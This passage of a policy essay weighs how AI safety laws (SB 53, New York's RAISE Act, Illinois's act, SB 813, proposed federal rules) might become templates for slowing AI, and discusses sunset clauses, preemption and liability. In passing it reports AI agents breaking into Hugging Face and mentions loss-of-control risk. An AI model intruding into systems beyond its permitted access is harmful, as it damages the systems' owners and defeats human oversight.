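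Export controls are an example of rules that expanded over time. Ball described the Biden administration's controls on AI chips as a case study in how "rules beget more rules" (post collected in Ball 2025). The government restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, closed gaps in the rules in 2023 and 2024, and announced a system covering most of the world in January 2025. Each later round partly addressed ways buyers had found around the previous one. The last round also covered the parameters of some AI models, using the familiar threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

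Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw that last rule, so even in this sequence the rules did not only get stricter. The underlying legal powers remained, and the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic the following year. A law that nobody regarded as AI safety regulation may therefore provide a template for slowing AI.

### People who want the template

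Many people in the industry now want governments to be able to slow AI down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

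The letter says society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it does not ask for a slowdown now. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the request is to prepare mechanisms for later. The signatories are thus asking for what Ball warns against. The main reason for their request, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

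Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that he and other safety advocates had supported measures that "preserve optionality" and "tee up a fast reaction in the future", including the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In 2023 and 2024, he thought a stricter law would probably miss the real dangers because nobody knew what form they would take. He expected disclosure to produce evidence that legislators could use later.

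Amodei now wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or withdraw a model that failed. By November he had gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a five-part law that begins with risk assessments of the kind SB 53 already requires and ends with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves and a general pacing of the frontier. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads these five parts as a minimum and reports that Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws.

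This is the best evidence that supporters of modest laws see them as a first step, because an important supporter has said so. It is weaker evidence that the laws caused the stricter demands. Amodei gives other reasons for changing his mind, above all the ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview to find serious weaknesses in computer systems, the growing use of AI to build AI, and the Hugging Face intrusion. He would very probably have asked for an aviation-style agency after those events even if California had never passed SB 53. The earlier laws may still make it easier for him to get one.

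Supporters of compulsory audits sometimes argue more directly that audits could prepare the way for a pause. A pause would need inspectors, agreed tests, and a legal right to see unreleased models, which would take years to build from nothing. Audits would put these in place while AI development continued. If the evidence became alarming, the government could raise the standard until no model passed, which would amount to a pause. Those supporters see this as an advantage, but Ball would see it as proof of his argument, since an official could stop the industry without another vote.

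A template is useful because legislation is slow. In a passage of his September essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei complains that laws take time while AI moves quickly. If Congress normally needs two years to pass a strict law and an existing agency could act in six months, the template saves 18 months, though whether that is good depends on what the government does with the time.

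In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, an earlier law that became the template for a slowdown would have wasted time if the slowdown had come in 2023, but could be very valuable if it comes in 2027.

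Others think slowing down any time soon would be a mistake. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. If China kept going while America slowed, a template that made an American slowdown easier would be dangerous for the reason Trump gives.

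Two people could agree that SB 53 raises the chance of a strict law by five percentage points and still disagree about whether to support it. D in the formula measures only delay, and someone who thinks the delay would prevent a catastrophe should count the 18 extra days as a benefit.

Ball and Amodei both object to regulation that delays useful applications of AI. Amodei wants frontier models to face strict tests, but he worries that existing regulators will be too slow to approve medicines that AI helps to discover. He would presumably also object if teachers' unions used a safety agency to keep AI tutors out of homes. His proposal tries to prevent this by limiting the agency to the four risks and protecting it against political favouritism. Ball doubts that such limits would survive pressure from groups whose jobs were at stake. They therefore disagree partly about how dangerous AI is,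 and partly about whether a safety agency's power to block models can be limited to dangerous ones.

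## How could a rule be written so that it does not become a template?

Legislators who want a safety rule but fear what others might build on it can write limits into the law itself. These limits can restrict how long the rule lasts, whom it covers, or what officials can do with it. They are needed because states already reuse each other's work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to adopt a law on "the same core regulatory template".

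### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The law's supporters then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win one to repeal it. This addresses the inertia that Dickinson and Frazier blame for keeping bad statutes in force.

Some laws do expire this way. Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. But the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, had more than a dozen surveillance provisions that were originally due to expire at the end of 2005, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Congress extended them briefly, then made most of them permanent in March 2006. It renewed the rest several times before the last ones lapsed in 2020.

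Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) pointed out in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that there is little systematic evidence on which outcome is more common. A later study compared American states from 1963 to 2022. Quandt, one of its two authors, writes in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunsets on whole agencies had the most consistent benefits. Sunsets on individual rules helped only when legislators actually reviewed the rule and it lapsed unless they acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". For AI, this suggests putting the expiry date on an office, such as the one New York is creating, rather than only on the duty to publish a framework. Another reason to put it there is that Ball expects an office to look for more work.

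Dickinson and Frazier want a rule to be renewed only if there is evidence that it reduces risk. Such evidence is hard to get for a rule against rare disasters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without the law and 1% with it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then 94% without the law and 97% with it, so legislators would learn almost nothing from three such years. They would have to judge the law by smaller incidents and near misses, which they would know about only if companies reported them.

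A useful law can also lapse by accident. A federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorist attacks expired in July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and two years later Congress had still not revived it.

Earlier research cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) suggests that bills with a sunset clause are also more likely to pass. Sunset clauses could therefore lead to more safety laws, including strict ones, even though they make each law easier to end.

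### Delayed starts and compulsory reviews

A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as the enforcer having enough qualified staff. It is meant to prevent paperwork that nobody can assess, and to keep an unprepared office from filling its time with other work.

The state laws use fixed dates instead. In Illinois, large developers must have an outside audit every year from January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The audit requirement takes effect in January 2028 even if they haven't built it by then.

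A true sunrise clause avoids that problem but lets opponents stop the law by denying the enforcer funding. It can also delay the law for a long time while a definition is agreed. According to Khan's analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled. If an AI law had to wait for an agreed test of whether a model could escape human control, it might not take effect until after it was needed.

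A compulsory review reduces safety less, because the rule stays in force while someone examines it. Dickinson and Frazier say the statute should specify who reviews the rule, what they measure, and which findings lead to revision or repeal. The choice of reviewer may matter least of the three. According to the John Locke Foundation, a 2012 study by Russell Sobel and John Dove of how the 50 states review their regulations found little evidence that it matters who does the review.

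The reviews in the AI laws are mostly advisory. From 2029, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires state officials to send legislators a yearly report on incidents, with any changes they recommend to the law. But no finding obliges anyone to change anything, and the officials don't have to measure whether the law has reduced risk.

### Who can change the definitions

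Compute thresholds become outdated, so someone has to update them. An agency that can do this alone can respond quickly, but it can also bring more companies under its authority, which is one of the ways Ball expects a regulator to grow.

California chose the cautious option in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purpose.

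The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* doubts that the department can persuade the legislature. It says algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, they become nearly five times as efficient in three years, so a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 2 × 10²⁵. If legislators ignored the department's advice for three years, the law would not cover the newer model.

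One compromise would let the agency raise the threshold but allow only the legislature to lower it. The agency could then release companies from the law but not bring more under it. The drawback for safety is that a dangerous model efficient enough to fall below the threshold would stay outside the law until legislators acted.

### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers would make the definition of a model less important. State legislators have partly adopted the idea. New York's amended RAISE Act defines large developers by California's revenue test instead of by compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But all three states kept a compute threshold for models.

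The risk is that a small company builds something dangerous. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". So the text of even this narrow law raises the possibility of a later one.

Regulating companies also creates a list of them. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This is a registration duty, met mainly by filing a form with details such as the company's owners and contacts, but it is worded like a licence. Legislators could turn it into an approval rule for development as well as release by letting the agency reject statements, and that change might take only a sentence. For anyone worried about templates, this clause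 deserves scrutiny before the audits, which have received much more attention.

### An evaluator that cannot block a release

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would limit the evaluator's power. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had enough expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not block their release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

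The most direct way to turn testing into a pause is for officials to raise the standard until no model passes, and this design would prevent that. It also limits delay. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of releases is a legitimate aim, but points out that the design removes "the only hard stop." Neither the published warning nor a later lawsuit would undo a pandemic caused by a model.

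The deadline makes this worse when the evaluator is short of staff. If CAISI could complete 12 evaluations a year and companies released 30 models that needed one, 18 would go out without a finished evaluation. The deadline also gives developers a reason to prefer a slow agency, since they can release their models when time runs out. If they needed a permit, they would have a reason to support a well-funded agency. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

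Officials can get around a time limit and legislators can remove it, as happened with the FDA's old 180-day deadline. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled thalidomide, kept finding the manufacturer's application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the clock. An AI law could forbid officials to restart the clock, but that would also stop a reviewer like Kelsey from delaying a dangerous system, and a future Congress could still remove the deadline.

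### Federal law in place of state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Such a law would stop states from copying and tightening one another's rules, and would prevent California from setting a standard for people who can't vote there. Under OpenAI's plan, Congress would adopt what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common and override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

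Khan warns that Congress could override the states at once, while the tests and qualified auditors that the federal system needs could take years to develop. In the meantime, SB 53's duties might be gone with nothing working in their place. Congress could avoid this gap by adding a sunrise clause to the override, which would keep state laws in force until the federal system was operating. Khan also expects long court battles over which risks count as the same.

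The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* proposes blocking new state rules until a federal system exists. It cites as precedent a 2004 law that restricted new safety rules for commercial spaceflight during a "learning period". The growth of that industry is encouraging, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because the learning period concerned the safety of people who chose to fly. Companies still needed a federal licence for each launch to protect people on the ground, and the people whom an AI-designed virus would harm are more like those on the ground. A temporary ban on rules can also be as hard to end as a rule. Congress meant the learning period to end in 2012 but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2028.

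Preemption may not reassure people who mainly fear a powerful regulator. With one federal agency, one act of Congress could tighten the rules for the whole country. California and Illinois have a milder way to avoid duplication. Officials can designate a federal standard as equivalent, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's rules on incident reports. Illinois accepts only a standard that also requires outside audits.

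### Courts and liability

Dickinson and Frazier think American legislators are unlikely to write laws with sunsets, sunrises and serious reviews, because voters reward visible action more than patience. Dickinson and Frazier would therefore rely mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Judges can apply an old standard such as reasonable care to a new technology. Lawsuits also reveal how a product failed, and they don't require a specialised agency, which would look for more work. Defamation law, for example, already applies if a company learns that its model's damaging statement about someone is false and keeps publishing it.

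The main difficulty with this approach is Ball's concession that a disaster could cost far more than any company owns. The threat of a lawsuit then also gives the company too little reason to prevent the disaster. If a precaution would remove a chance p of causing harm H, and the company has assets A, the most that liability alone would lead it to spend is:

greatest worthwhile spending = p × min(H, A)

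Suppose a company with $500 billion of assets could remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic. Removing it is worth $10 billion to society, but the company would spend at most $500 million because it can't lose more than its assets. Liability works much better for ordinary harms, where the company's assets exceed the harm and it faces the full cost.

Judges create templates too. In 1963 California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer of a power tool liable for a defect without proof of negligence. Most other states adopted similar rules within about 15 years, often through their own courts. Leaving AI to judges avoids creating a new agency, but it doesn't stop stricter rules from spreading between states.

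### What the enacted laws contain

California has also tried a voluntary approach. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising expert AI auditors, known as independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one to build or release a model. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

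None of the four laws appears to have an expiry date. They limit official power in other ways.

| Device | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | Illinois SB 315 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| Updating | Agency advises, legislature decides | New office can make rules | Agency advises, legislature decides | Agency revises its own criteria |
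| Strictest duties | Large companies | Large companies | Large companies | None for developers |
| Power to block a release | No | No | No, but developers must register | No |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No | No | Creates no new liability by itself |

The ban on private lawsuits is probably the most useful of these limits, because such suits turned environmental impact statements into an obstacle. New York's law has the weakest protection against growth in its requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules.

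SB 813 is as mild as a safety law can be, but it would create the pool of approved auditors that a compulsory system needs. Those auditors may not be very independent at first. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

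### A testing duty with two limits

Suppose a law requires the largest developers to let a government evaluator test, before release, whether each new model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Legislators set the law to expire after three years and limit the testing to 30 days, after which the developer may release the model.

| Fear | Effect of the two limits |
|---|---|
| Tests drag on for months | Answered, if officials can't restart the clock |
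| The office continues after its purpose has gone | Partly answered, since legislators must vote to keep it |
| Legislators add unrelated duties | Not answered, and renewal gives them an occasion |
| Other states copy the definitions | Not answered |
| A disaster leads to a much stricter law | Not answered, since legislators can remove both limits |
| A dangerous model is released before testing ends | Made worse by the 30-day limit |

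The limit holds the direct delay to 30 days if developers keep working while they wait.

The sunset reduces the indirect delay only modestly. In the earlier example, a rise from 20% to 25% in the chance of a strict later law adds 18 days of expected delay. If half of that effect would come after the third year, and there is a 40% chance that the duty lapses, the sunset removes a fifth of it (0.5 × 0.4), leaving about 15 days. By then, other legislatures could also have copied the law's definitions and tests, and those copies would survive its expiry.

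Legislators can also expand a law when they renew it. The bill that renewed the Patriot Act in 2006 also restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. If a popular AI law needed renewal every three years, legislators could use each renewal to add something like Utah's child protection plans.

The timing could also be bad for safety. If the duty had begun in January 2023, it would have expired in January 2026, about six months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Legislators would have decided whether to renew it based mostly on evidence from weaker models. The duty might not have prevented the intrusion, but a lapse would have dispersed evaluators with three years of practice just as the models became more dangerous.

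### Is a better law on offer?

Salib says that people who reject a safety bill because its drafting is imperfect should be able to describe a better law and have some reason to think legislators will pass it. Complaints about vague terms or limited enforcement budgets apply to almost any law, so they can't by themselves justify rejecting one. He also saw no need to override state laws before any bad ones existed, since Congress could do so later.

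He was right that Congress would not soon provide an alternative. But New York produced a version that met several of the critics' objections. Governor Hochul complained that the bill she signed lacked "adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it closer to California's law and cut the penalties. Some of the criticism therefore led to a clearer law rather than no law. The result was less favourable for keeping the law from becoming a template, because the same amendments gave a new office the power to make rules.

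Dickinson and Frazier's proposal does poorly on Salib's test, because they recommend adaptive statutes but predict that legislators won't write them. They can answer that the common law is already in force, so it needs no vote. That answer works for most harms, but not for a catastrophe that causes more damage than any company could pay for.

A deeper objection is that designing a law to make a slowdown impossible means deciding in advance that no slowdown will be justified. The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" want to keep that decision open. A legislature can't bind its successors anyway, so the design would mainly matter in an emergency, when there would be no time to change the law.

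Legislators could instead limit each use of the power to stop a model. For example, officials could hold a release for two weeks, but would have to persuade a judge to extend the hold. American courts already have a similar rule for emergencies. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. The Commerce Department's controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days without needing a judge's approval. Ball could still object that judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and that a later legislature could extend the two-week limit to six months.
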